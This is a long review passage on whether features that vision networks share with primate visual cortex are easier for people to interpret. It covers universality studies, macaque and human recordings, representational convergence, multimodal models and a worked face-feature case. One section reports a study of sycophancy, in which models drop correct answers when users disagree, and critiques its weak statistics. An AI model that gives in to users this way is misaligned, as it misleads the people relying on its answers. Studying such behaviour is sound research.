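Researchers can't silence neurons or run a macaque experiment for every feature in a large network, so they need a way to choose which features to study first. Agreement with the brain could guide that choice if the features a network shares with the cortex are also the ones people can understand. Recordings could then help researchers find the interpretable parts of a model, even when the recordings can't confirm what any single part does.

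There is some reason to expect brain-aligned features to be easier to interpret. A feature that recurs across many separately trained networks probably reflects something in the images rather than an accident of one training run. People and other primates grow up seeing similar scenes, so their visual cortex may have the same feature, and people may have a word for it.

### Splitting 162 models into comparable dimensions

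In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this reasoning on 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They ran each model on the same 22,248 photographs, 12 from each of 1,854 object categories.

The units of different models don't correspond one to one, so the researchers started from similarities between images, as RSA does. From each model's last layer before the output, they made a table $\mathbf{S}$ of the similarity between every pair of photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, which they approximated as

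$$\mathbf{S} \approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{W}^\top, \qquad \mathbf{W} \ge 0$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ has a row for each photograph and 50 columns. Each column is a dimension, and it gives every photograph a value of zero or more. One dimension might have high values for food and values near zero for everything else. Two photographs count as similar if they have high values on the same dimensions.

These dimensions stay the same when a layer's axes rotate, so the results can't support a claim about a particular unit. The dimensions are neither units nor SAE entries.

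To find out how often a dimension recurs, the researchers paired the 50 dimensions of one model with the 50 of another, one to one, so that the total agreement was as high as possible. The universality of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average agreement with its partners in the other models:

$$\text{universality}(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\frac{\left(\mathbf{w}_{m,k}\cdot\mathbf{w}_{m',\pi(k)}\right)^2}{\|\mathbf{w}_{m,k}\|^2\,\|\mathbf{w}_{m',\pi(k)}\|^2}$$

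Here $M$ is 162, $\mathbf{w}_{m,k}$ is the column of values for dimension $k$ of model $m$, and $\pi(k)$ is its partner in model $m'$. If a dimension has the values 2, 1 and 0 for three photographs and its partner has 1, 2 and 0, their agreement is $4^2/(5\times 5) = 0.64$. Columns without negative values overlap a little even when unrelated. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the photographs in one model, found the agreement that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded, and rescaled the scores to make this level zero.

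The corrected scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated factorizations of the same model agreed with a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimension fell well short of perfect recurrence. Most models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

Untrained networks had an average universality score of 0.047 when the researchers compared them with the trained models, close to the 0.030 for random noise and far below the trained models' average of 0.196. But the average was 0.223 when they compared untrained networks only with one another. Universality measures agreement within a chosen set of models, and that agreement need not come from learning.

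### What people saw in the dimensions

The researchers then asked people online to judge 1,059 dimensions, chosen to represent the full set of 8,100. For each dimension, a participant saw the 64 photographs with the highest values, at most one per category. The participant said whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither.

The majority answer was "neither" for 78 percent of the least universal dimensions and 4 percent of the most universal. For 80 percent of the most universal dimensions, the majority answer involved a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance.

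The individual labels are noisy. When the researchers split a dimension's raters into two groups, the groups chose the same majority label in only 57 percent of splits. "Appearance" and "neither" were especially easy to confuse, so some dimensions that follow a subtle texture may have counted as uninterpretable. But the link between universality and concepts doesn't depend on the raters. More universal dimensions tended to have values that were better predicted by a language model's representation of the category names, with a correlation of 0.62. Universality had no such correlation with how well simple image statistics, such as contrast and color, predicted those values.

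The last layer before the output tends to represent object categories, so the researchers repeated the rating study at three earlier layers. Near the input, raters labeled only 3 percent of dimensions as purely conceptual but still found the more universal dimensions easier to interpret (correlation of 0.46). More universal dimensions therefore tend to be easier to interpret even when they don't correspond to object categories.

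### Universal dimensions and macaque IT

Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions with brain activity using Papale and colleagues' macaque recordings, which cover the same photographs. They fitted a linear map from each model's 50 dimensions to 298 IT sites in two monkeys. Models with higher average universality better predicted both IT responses (r = 0.74) and human odd-one-out judgments (r = 0.76).

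These correlations compare whole models, so they don't show which dimensions account for the differences. For a more direct test, the researchers divided each model's dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 least universal. The more universal half predicted IT significantly better. It also predicted 42 percent of the human judgments, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing.

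Object categories could explain part of this, because both IT responses and universal dimensions cluster by category. Adjusting for how strongly each model's dimensions followed categories left the correlation with IT prediction at 0.76 but lowered the correlation with human judgments to 0.58. However, the adjustment uses only one average per model. The researchers also tried to measure universality within single categories, but 12 photographs per category were too few to give scores above chance.

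Changing a model's training provides better evidence than comparing existing models. Muttenthaler and colleagues had trained a teacher model to match human similarity judgments, then trained nine vision models to imitate it. Mahner and colleagues compared the nine with their original versions:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average universality | 0.203 | 0.258 |
| Human odd-one-out judgments predicted | 48.0% | 57.9% |
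| Average correlation with macaque IT | 0.352 | 0.404 |

Universality rose in eight of the nine models, so training toward human judgments also improved the prediction of macaque neurons. Whether the models became easier to interpret is unknown, because the researchers report no ratings of the new dimensions.

### How much of a model the universal dimensions cover

Mahner and colleagues tested whether the universal dimensions make up most of a model by removing each dimension in turn and measuring how much less of the similarity table the remaining 49 could explain. The loss was unrelated to universality, with a correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions and a median of 0.08 within models. On average, removing a dimension that nobody could name caused about as much loss as removing one for food or animals.

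Suppose a researcher perfectly explains a model's 25 most universal dimensions. If the other 25 contribute as much, the explanation covers about half of the structure that the 50 dimensions capture. The other half contains most of the dimensions that people can't describe. It probably also contains anything peculiar to that model, such as an unusual shortcut, because the other models lack it. The same problem arises with Muzellec and Kar's "unique" units, which could not be predicted from macaque IT.

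Like those units, some model-specific dimensions may have little effect on the model's answers. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions from their description of each model, not from the running model.

### Shared dimensions in human visual cortex

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found a similar link between universality and brain similarity using human fMRI. The study examined more than 200,000 principal components from sets of networks that differed in their starting weights, architecture or task. A component's universality was the typical correlation between the component and linear predictions of it from other networks. Its brain similarity was how well the fMRI responses of eight people predicted it. Like reverse predictivity, this measure includes components that have no counterpart in the brain.

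Most components scored near zero on both universality and similarity to the brain, and a small group scored high on both. The two measures correlated at 0.61 to 0.68 in the three sets of trained networks. Components with more variance tend to score higher on both, and adjusting for the components' rank lowered the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40. Mahner and colleagues report that Hosseini and colleagues (2024) also found that structure shared across models matches human visual cortex better than structure specific to one model.

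The universal components of late layers also grouped images by meaning. Among networks trained on different tasks, similarities between images on the 100 most universal components correlated at 0.37 with similarities between the images' captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal components.

When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its ten, or even five, most universal components, its RSA match to the human brain stayed about the same or rose slightly. A network can therefore lose much of what is specific to it without matching the brain less well. This doesn't contradict Mahner and colleagues' finding that model-specific dimensions matter just as much as universal ones, because the two studies removed dimensions from different sets and measured different losses. Chen and Bonner started with all the principal components, most of which have little variance, and measured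 the match to the brain. Mahner and colleagues started with 50 dimensions that each capture a noticeable part of a model's structure, and measured how well the remaining dimensions described the model.

The result also doesn't imply that human vision uses only five or ten dimensions, because RSA depends mostly on the strongest sources of variation. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people's brains share visual dimensions across nearly four orders of magnitude, and that methods limited to the most prominent ones miss most of the information. The few dimensions that preserve an RSA score are therefore a poor guide to everything a model and the brain share.

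### The gap between brain-aligned and interpretable

None of these results directly compares the interpretability of individual dimensions with their similarity to the brain. Each quantity goes with universality, but that doesn't guarantee that they go with each other. If universality correlates at $a$ with interpretability and at $b$ with brain similarity, the correlation between interpretability and brain similarity can be as low as

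$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Mahner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between a dimension's universality and the share of raters who found it interpretable. Chen and Bonner found a correlation of 0.65 between universality and brain similarity across networks of different architectures. If both figures applied to the same dimensions, the correlation between brain similarity and interpretability could be anything from −0.28 to 0.99. A positive value is more plausible, since universal dimensions tend to be conceptual and IT separates many kinds of object, but neither group measured it. Researchers could measure it with Mahner and colleagues' data by predicting each rated dimension from the IT responses and comparing the accuracy with the ratings.

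### Testing whether people understand a feature

A person can see that 64 photographs have something in common and still be unable to predict how the model will respond to another one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used stricter tests on six vision transformers. Two were image classifiers trained with labels, and four were foundation models, which engineers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

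The researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of each model and selected entries that mattered for its classification of a fixed set of 559 images. They showed participants each entry's feature visualization and nine photographs that activated it strongly, with maps of where it was active. In one test, participants clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new image. In another, they described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 participants and about 13,400 responses.

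| Model | Training | Clicks (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | no labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | no labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the classifier of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for both clicks and agreement. This is a reason to be cautious about the ratings in the 162-model study, which recorded whether people thought they saw a pattern but did not test them on new images.

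The results also depend on the test used. In an older test, people choose which of two new images activates a feature more. Colin and colleagues repeated it with example images that carried almost no information about the feature. People still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 54 percent for a vision transformer, because they had found other ways to eliminate the wrong answer. Subtracting these baselines reversed the published ranking of the two models.

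Interpretability had no statistically significant correlation with performance on image classification, segmentation or grouping parts into objects. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent, but six models are too few to establish this, because a correlation across six models has to reach about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. All six correlations for classification and segmentation were negative, and one was −0.77, so models that perform better could still be somewhat less interpretable.

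Two other properties did correlate with interpretability. One was how concentrated a feature's activity was within an image, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 depending on the measure. It is easier to point to what a feature responds to when its activity is confined to a wheel than when it is spread over a whole street scene. The other was agreement with people's coarse similarity judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. These correlations were 0.84 or 0.85 on one set of judgments, but 0.60 to 0.71 and not significant on another. Interpretability showed no clear relationship with agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, or with relying on the same parts of an image as people do.

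The study included no neural recordings, so it links interpretability to human judgments and not to the cortex. It also reports 27 of these correlations from the same six models, so a few could be high by chance. Still, its results match those of the 162-model study: people understand a model's features more easily when the model organizes objects into broad groups as they do.

### Whether models converge on one representation

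A broader proposal would explain why universal, brain-like and interpretable features might coincide. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging on one representation. It reports that as vision models and language models grow, the distances between items in one kind of model increasingly resemble those in the other. It suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If brains approach it too, the features that models share with brains would be the ones that describe the world accurately.

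Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when the representations being compared are unrelated. One cause is width, because the CKA expected by chance between two unrelated layers grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of images. With 10,000 images, two unrelated layers would have a CKA of about 0.01 if each had 100 independent, equally strong dimensions, and about 0.09 if each had 1,000.

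Greater depth also makes a high score by luck more likely, because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the images in one model, repeating the whole comparison, and rescaling the real score against the scores from shuffled images. After this correction, CKA and other measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size. Larger models still matched more closely in which items were each other's nearest neighbors, but not in the distances between those neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also argues that models converge on relations between items and not on exact geometry.

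The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that it can remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in CKA kept its direction after the correction. Whether models converge overall therefore remains open, but the evidence for shared neighbors is stronger. Shared neighbors would support the claim that two models group the same images together, but not that they use the same features to do so.

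Similarity can also come from architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 with one another, and training lowered it to 0.612.

These problems affect the 162-model study less because it used one layer and 50 dimensions for every model and corrected for chance. It found no reliable relationship between a model's universality and its number of parameters (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Vision models therefore share some dimensions, but the study found no evidence that larger or more accurate models share more of them.

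### Everyday objects, human tasks and familiar names

Models might also agree because people built them for similar purposes. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) develops this explanation. An organism's umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. A bee's umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans can't see. Vision models learn from photographs people took of their surroundings, often with labels people chose, and engineers judge them on tasks people find useful. Bosch and colleagues therefore expect models to share features with human brains wherever the constraints on the two overlap, even if there is no single best representation of reality.

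Chen and Bonner give an extreme example of how the choice of models can create universality. If researchers trained many networks to count the red pixels in an image, the red-pixel count would score high on universality within that set but reveal nothing about vision. The 162-model study has less extreme cases. Networks trained for specialized tasks such as estimating depth had low universality, as did an additional network trained only on faces. These networks may have features that are good for their own tasks but that few of the other models' tasks require.

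Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality, but several of their comparisons were too small to rule out large effects. For instance, among ten networks trained without labels, those that learned by contrasting images had much higher universality than the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The choice of images and raters narrows the test further. The photographs show everyday objects, selected by category, and the raters were members of the public. Suppose a dimension responds precisely to light scattering beneath a surface, as it does in wax, grapes and skin. Its top photographs would come from unrelated categories, and most raters would probably answer "neither", though a specialist in computer graphics might name the property at once. "Uninterpretable" in this study means that ordinary viewers saw no common property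 in 64 photographs, which is weaker than saying that no one could understand the dimension.

Some evidence suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation. In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained on separate collections of photographs of objects, complex scenes, faces and places. The networks still shared some dimensions, and those were the most similar to the human brain. But all four collections show the human world. Raugel and colleagues instead trained copies of DINOv3 on satellite pictures and on microscope images of cells, and both copies became better at predicting human brain activity.

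Raugel and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the features of those copies. Doing so would help separate the explanations, especially with raters who know the material, such as pathologists for the cell images. If the features that match the visual cortex are also the ones people can interpret in a model trained on cell images, shared exposure to everyday objects can't be the reason. If the pathologists can interpret many features that have no counterpart in the cortex, agreement with the brain indicates only what most people already have names for.

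## What carries over to multimodal models

Premise 5 is that findings from the tested networks also hold for multimodal models, which take in images and text and answer questions about the images. These models contain an image encoder much like the networks that researchers have compared with neurons. They also contain a language model, which is usually larger and does many things that monkeys don't.

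### How an image reaches the language model

In a common design, an image encoder (usually a vision transformer) turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then receives the converted patches and the user's words as one sequence and writes an answer.

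The encoder is the only part with a clear counterpart in the ventral stream. Both turn an image into responses, and a weighted sum of those responses can identify objects. The projector has no obvious counterpart. The language model combines the image with the question and general knowledge, which in people involves much more of the brain than the ventral stream.

To compare the whole model with a brain, researchers have to choose where in the sequence to measure. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) measures Qwen3-VL, an open-weights model, at a marker that follows the image. Each position can draw only on earlier positions, so this marker can draw on the whole image but not on any text after it. The paper calls the marker the bottleneck between vision and language. The marker is a convenient place to measure, but it is not a true bottleneck. Later text positions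 can also draw on the image patches directly, so a feature missing from the marker could still affect the answer.

Because each position can use information only from earlier positions, a question that comes after the image cannot change the activations at the image's positions. In the macaques that Fide and colleagues recorded, by contrast, a task changed IT responses to the same images.

### Image encoders that learn from captions

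Many multimodal models use an image encoder trained like CLIP's. In CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder are trained together so that their outputs are similar for an image and its caption but different for mismatched pairs. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reported that CLIP predicted responses in human high-level visual cortex better than models trained only on images. Learning from language might explain this, but so might CLIP's much larger and more varied set of training images.

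To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues compared a CLIP-style model with one trained on the same images without captions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, report that CLIP's advantage shrank in this comparison and remained mainly in regions selective for bodies and faces. *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models* also held the architecture and training images constant and found mixed results. Much of CLIP's original advantage therefore probably came from its training images.

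Chen and colleagues also looked for an effect of language. They compared three encoders with the same ResNet-50 architecture: CLIP's, one trained on category labels, and MoCo, which learned without labels. Using RSA, they measured how well CLIP matched human visual cortex after removing everything the other two encoders could explain. CLIP still explained some of what remained in all four fMRI datasets, including one from 32 deaf people who named pictures in sign language.

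In three of the datasets, people were naming objects or recalling their typical color, so the tasks may have involved language. In the fourth, three people only watched for odd images, and CLIP still explained something extra in each person.

The researchers also studied 33 stroke patients. Patients with more damage to the connection between visual cortex and a language region, the left angular gyrus, had visual responses that matched CLIP less and MoCo more. This is hard to explain if CLIP's advantage comes only from its training images, since the encoders were the same for every patient. The finding is still a correlation, and patients with more damage may differ in other ways.

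### Predicting neurons from captions alone

A language model can predict visual responses without receiving the image. In *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2022) used fMRI responses from eight people who had looked at photographs of everyday scenes. Other people had written captions for the photographs, and a text model turned each caption into a list of 512 numbers. Similarities between these lists matched similarities between brain responses better than similarities based on the object categories in each photograph did.

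Doerig and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to produce the caption lists from the photographs. Its last layer matched the brain responses better than the caption lists did, so the responses also contain visual information that the captions leave out. The published version of the study, *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, reports that image networks trained this way matched the brain responses better than many leading models trained on far more data.

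In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of caption and five language models on 906 of the same photographs. In human brain regions selective for faces, bodies and places, the best captions predicted responses nearly as well as image encoders did. The short captions written by people did worst. In the place regions, replacing them with long machine-written captions raised the correlation from about 0.32 to 0.36.

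The language models in this study had no access to the photographs, but the captions came from a visual system, human or artificial, that had already recognized the objects and selected which ones to mention.

Monkeys provide a useful test because language cannot have shaped their visual cortex. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) uses the responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 photographs. The macaque recordings come from 394 sites in IT in five animals and 34 sites in V1 in the sixth. The table gives the average prediction scores of 13 vision models, 10 vision models trained with captions, and 16 language models given five human captions for each photograph.

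| Recordings | Vision | Vision trained with captions | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque IT | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque V1 (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

The table supports premise 5 for image encoders. Encoders trained with captions predicted neural responses about as well as encoders trained without them, in both species. The other limits on what a prediction score can show also apply to image encoders.

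### Why captions can predict a monkey's neurons

Suppose an IT site responds more strongly when a photograph contains an animal, and this accounts for 40 percent of its explainable variation. A language model represents captions that mention dogs, cows and birds with similar vectors, so a map fitted from those vectors to the site's responses can learn to predict a stronger response to any photograph whose caption mentions an animal. If the map captures only this distinction, its noise-corrected correlation with the site is $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$. This doesn't require the monkey to have a word for animals or the language model to know what they look like, because the person who wrote the caption saw the animal in the photograph and named it.

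Conwell and colleagues argue more broadly that visual cortex and language both reflect the structure of the visible world, so models of either can end up with similar representations. This fits the evidence that vision and language models partly converge, although researchers dispute how much. It also explains why captions, which rarely describe edges and contrast, predict activity in early visual areas poorly.

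The main rival explanation is that language shapes human vision. Conwell and colleagues tested it by predicting human responses from macaque IT, the best vision model and the best language model together. Of the variation these sources could explain, 67 percent was shared between macaque IT and at least one of the models. The vision model alone accounted for 18.4 percent and the language model alone for 14.6 percent. They conclude that language does not explain the difference between the species.

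Their reverse analysis is more compatible with an effect of language. When they predicted macaque IT from human responses and the two models, the vision model alone accounted for 11.8 percent and the language model alone for almost nothing. Captions therefore add information about human responses that the macaque recordings and the vision model did not supply, but they add almost none about macaque responses. This information could come from language or from people's greater familiarity with the scenes. The recording methods also differ, since the macaque data cover only the first 150 milliseconds, while fMRI also picks up later feedback.

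The macaque results show that language isn't necessary for most of this prediction. They don't rule out an effect of language on human vision, so they are compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings in stroke patients.

### Objects, relations and two routes through the cortex

Researchers also disagree about which information in a caption predicts brain responses. In their published study, Doerig and colleagues credit the way language models combine words into a description of the whole scene. Other results suggest that the objects named in the caption are important. *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* found that nouns alone predicted responses in human ventral visual cortex well but verbs alone did not, while both worked well in lateral visual cortex. In human EEG recordings, *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*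 (2025) found that adding nouns or adjectives to a vision model improved its predictions, but adding verbs did not. Full captions helped more than nouns did, so a list of objects probably explains much of the effect but not all.

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 37 vision and language models with fMRI responses from eight people. It describes one route through the cortex that represents the layout of scenes and a lateral route, on the side of the brain, that represents people and animals. Vision models matched both routes. Language models trained to predict the next word matched mainly the lateral route, and matched it better than the vision models did. The language models' match to early visual areas and to the scene route was near zero or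 negative.

This seems to conflict with the studies in which captions predicted responses in place regions well. The use of RSA instead of a fitted map and the choice of language models can each explain part of the difference. Bavaresco and colleagues found that language models trained to judge the similarity of texts predicted brain responses better than models trained to predict the next word.

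The match in the lateral route may depend on a simple distinction between images with people or animals and images without them. When Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla removed the strongest shared dimension, which captured this distinction, agreement between people's brains fell by 30 percent in the lateral region and by 4 percent in the scene region. Language models already matched the lateral region at their first layer, and the match then rose and leveled off. Models that matched better at the first layer also tended to level off higher (correlation of 0.97). The researchers compare this to a "bag-of-concepts", in which the words matter more than how they combine.

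These results make a high score from the language part of a multimodal model harder to interpret, because the score could come from content that any good caption would provide. Researchers could check by giving the model a caption in place of the image. If the score is just as high, the match is not evidence that the model processes images as the cortex does.

*Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) found that vision models can also predict activity in human language areas while people read captions, only slightly less accurately than language models do. A good prediction therefore doesn't even establish whether a brain area processes images or words.

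### Multimodal units and concept cells

In 2021, Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same concept in a photograph, a drawing or written text. Quiroga and colleagues had already found seemingly similar "concept cells" in people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One of these cells, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", responded to the actress across viewpoints and contexts, and Lad and colleagues cite it as an example of very specific tuning. Some concept cells also respond to a person's written name.

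Concept cells are in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus. This region receives signals from the ventral stream but lies outside it. CLIP's multimodal units are in the late layers of an image encoder, which researchers would normally compare with IT. Macaque IT is therefore the wrong place to look for counterparts to these units, and recordings from a macaque could not show whether a cell responds to a written name.

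The resemblance also fails when a picture and a word conflict. When Goh and colleagues attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, whereas a person reads the label and still sees an apple. A unit and a cell can therefore respond to the same range of images even though the model and the brain use those responses very differently.

### What monkey recordings cannot reach

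People use multimodal models to read documents and charts, follow instructions about an image, and reason through problems in several steps. Macaque recordings could help test whether a model's image encoder separates letter shapes the way the visual cortex does, but they cannot show how the model gets from letters to meaning, or from the height of a bar to a sales figure. Researchers can train monkeys on simple visual tasks, but not on the open-ended instructions that users write.

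Human recordings can be used to study some of these abilities. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) uses data from people reading to examine whether training on images makes a model process text more like people do. It describes earlier evidence as mixed, with some comparisons favoring models trained on images and others models trained only on text.

Monkey recordings can reveal even less about how a model behaves toward users. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, in this case a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. They measured how well the image encoders of 12 multimodal models predicted human fMRI responses, then challenged each model's answers with 6,400 prompts. Overall, the match to the brain did not correlate significantly with sycophancy (−0.255). For V1 to V3,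 the correlation was −0.441, and the researchers conclude that a better match to these areas protects models from manipulation.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The confidence interval for the V1–V3 correlation excludes zero, but a standard test with 12 models gives a p-value of about 0.15. Only one of the 30 correlations between six brain regions and five kinds of manipulation was significant, about what chance would produce. The encoder also produces the same output for an image whether or not the user argues. A better encoder might give the language model clearer evidence, but the language model determines whether the system gives in to the user.

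### Why the visual part still matters

Current multimodal models still make simple visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of which include an image. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31 percent, and miscounting objects for 23 percent.

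Another AI model assigned these causes, and a second one attributed nearly the same share to perception (72 percent). The share partly reflects the choice of questions, because the researchers kept questions that had already made at least one model fail, so it does not estimate how often perception causes errors in everyday use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which contains 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

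More reasoning did little to fix the visual errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its reliability score rose by 42.4 percentage points on math and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. Once the model has misread an image, further reasoning may build on the mistake.

A visual error can start in the encoder or later, in the language model. If a model counts five keys as four, the encoder may have merged two of them, or the language model may have failed to use the information it received. Researchers could try to read the correct count from a weighted sum of the encoder's activations. If they can, the problem probably lies later in the model.

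Neural recordings could help when the encoder is at fault, by showing how visual cortex separates overlapping objects. This would require recordings made with images of several objects that vary in number, position and overlap. The images shown to macaques for Brain-Score's IT benchmark would not suffice, since each contains a single object.

### Which models outsiders can test

Researchers need a model's internal activations to compare it with neurons. All 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not give outsiders access to these activations. Outside researchers can therefore measure the models' answers but not how well their encoders predict neural responses.

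Researchers can run the comparison on models with public weights, such as Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Molmo. The brain studies of 2026 use such models with human data. *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?* (2026) compares layers of large multimodal models with EEG. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) makes a similar comparison with brain activity recorded while people played games.

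Results from public models may not apply to closed ones, whose encoders can differ in design and training. Developers of closed models could run published image sets through their encoders and release the activations. Other researchers could then compare the activations with existing macaque recordings without needing the weights.

### A worked case: a feature that detects faces

Suppose a developer trains an SAE on the last layer of an image encoder and claims that one entry detects faces. The claim could mean that the entry is active when an image contains a face, or that the model relies on the entry to answer questions about faces. Different evidence bears on each meaning.

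The developer should start with labeled images. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 photographs contain faces, and that the entry is active for 3,000 photographs, 2,700 of them with faces. Then 90 percent of the photographs that activate the entry contain faces, but the entry is inactive for 73 percent of the photographs with faces. A developer who looked only at the hundred photographs that activate it most could see a face in every one and not discover how many faces it misses. It might miss them because it responds only to faces seen from the front, while other entries respond to profiles.

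The test images should also include clocks, masks, the backs of heads, animal faces and the written word "face", since text can activate visual features in CLIP. The developer can use Lad and colleagues' method to generate new pictures from a verbal description. These pictures can go through the encoder itself, so the test doesn't depend on a digital twin.

Recordings from face-selective sites in macaque IT could then show whether the entry resembles something in primate vision. A correlation over all images is not enough, because anything that distinguishes faces from other objects will predict such a site. The developer should compare the entry with two simple alternatives: a label for whether the image contains a face, and a language model that receives only a caption. Suppose the results for one site are:

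| Predictor | Correlation over all images | Correlation among faces only |
|---|---|---|
| SAE entry | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Face label | 0.58 | none possible |
| Language model with captions | 0.59 | 0.10 |

The first column gives almost no reason to prefer the entry. The second shows that the entry also tracks differences between faces that the captions leave out. If this held for new images and other monkeys, and if ordinary units and a random SAE did worse, the match would support the entry. It would still be unclear which property of faces the entry and the site share, because researchers disagree about what face cells encode.

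To find out whether the model relies on the entry, the developer has to change it in the running model. If the layer's activations are $\mathbf{x}$, the entry's strength is $f_i$ and its direction is $\mathbf{d}_i$, removing its contribution gives

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The developer would then ask the model how many people are facing the camera, along with unrelated questions about the same images. The developer would repeat the test after removing other entries of similar strength. If only the answers about faces get worse, and only when the face entry is missing, the model relies on that entry. If nothing changes, other entries may carry the same information, so the developer should remove those too. Adding $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the activations for an image without faces would test whether the entry can make the model report a face.

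The intended use may require further tests. If the developer wants to use the entry to find and blur bystanders in photographs, the faces it misses matter most. Finding those misses requires labeled photographs of people with different ages and skin tones, including photographs with poor light or partly covered faces. Macaque recordings cannot replace these photographs, because an entry could predict the responses of face cells very well and still miss many bystanders.
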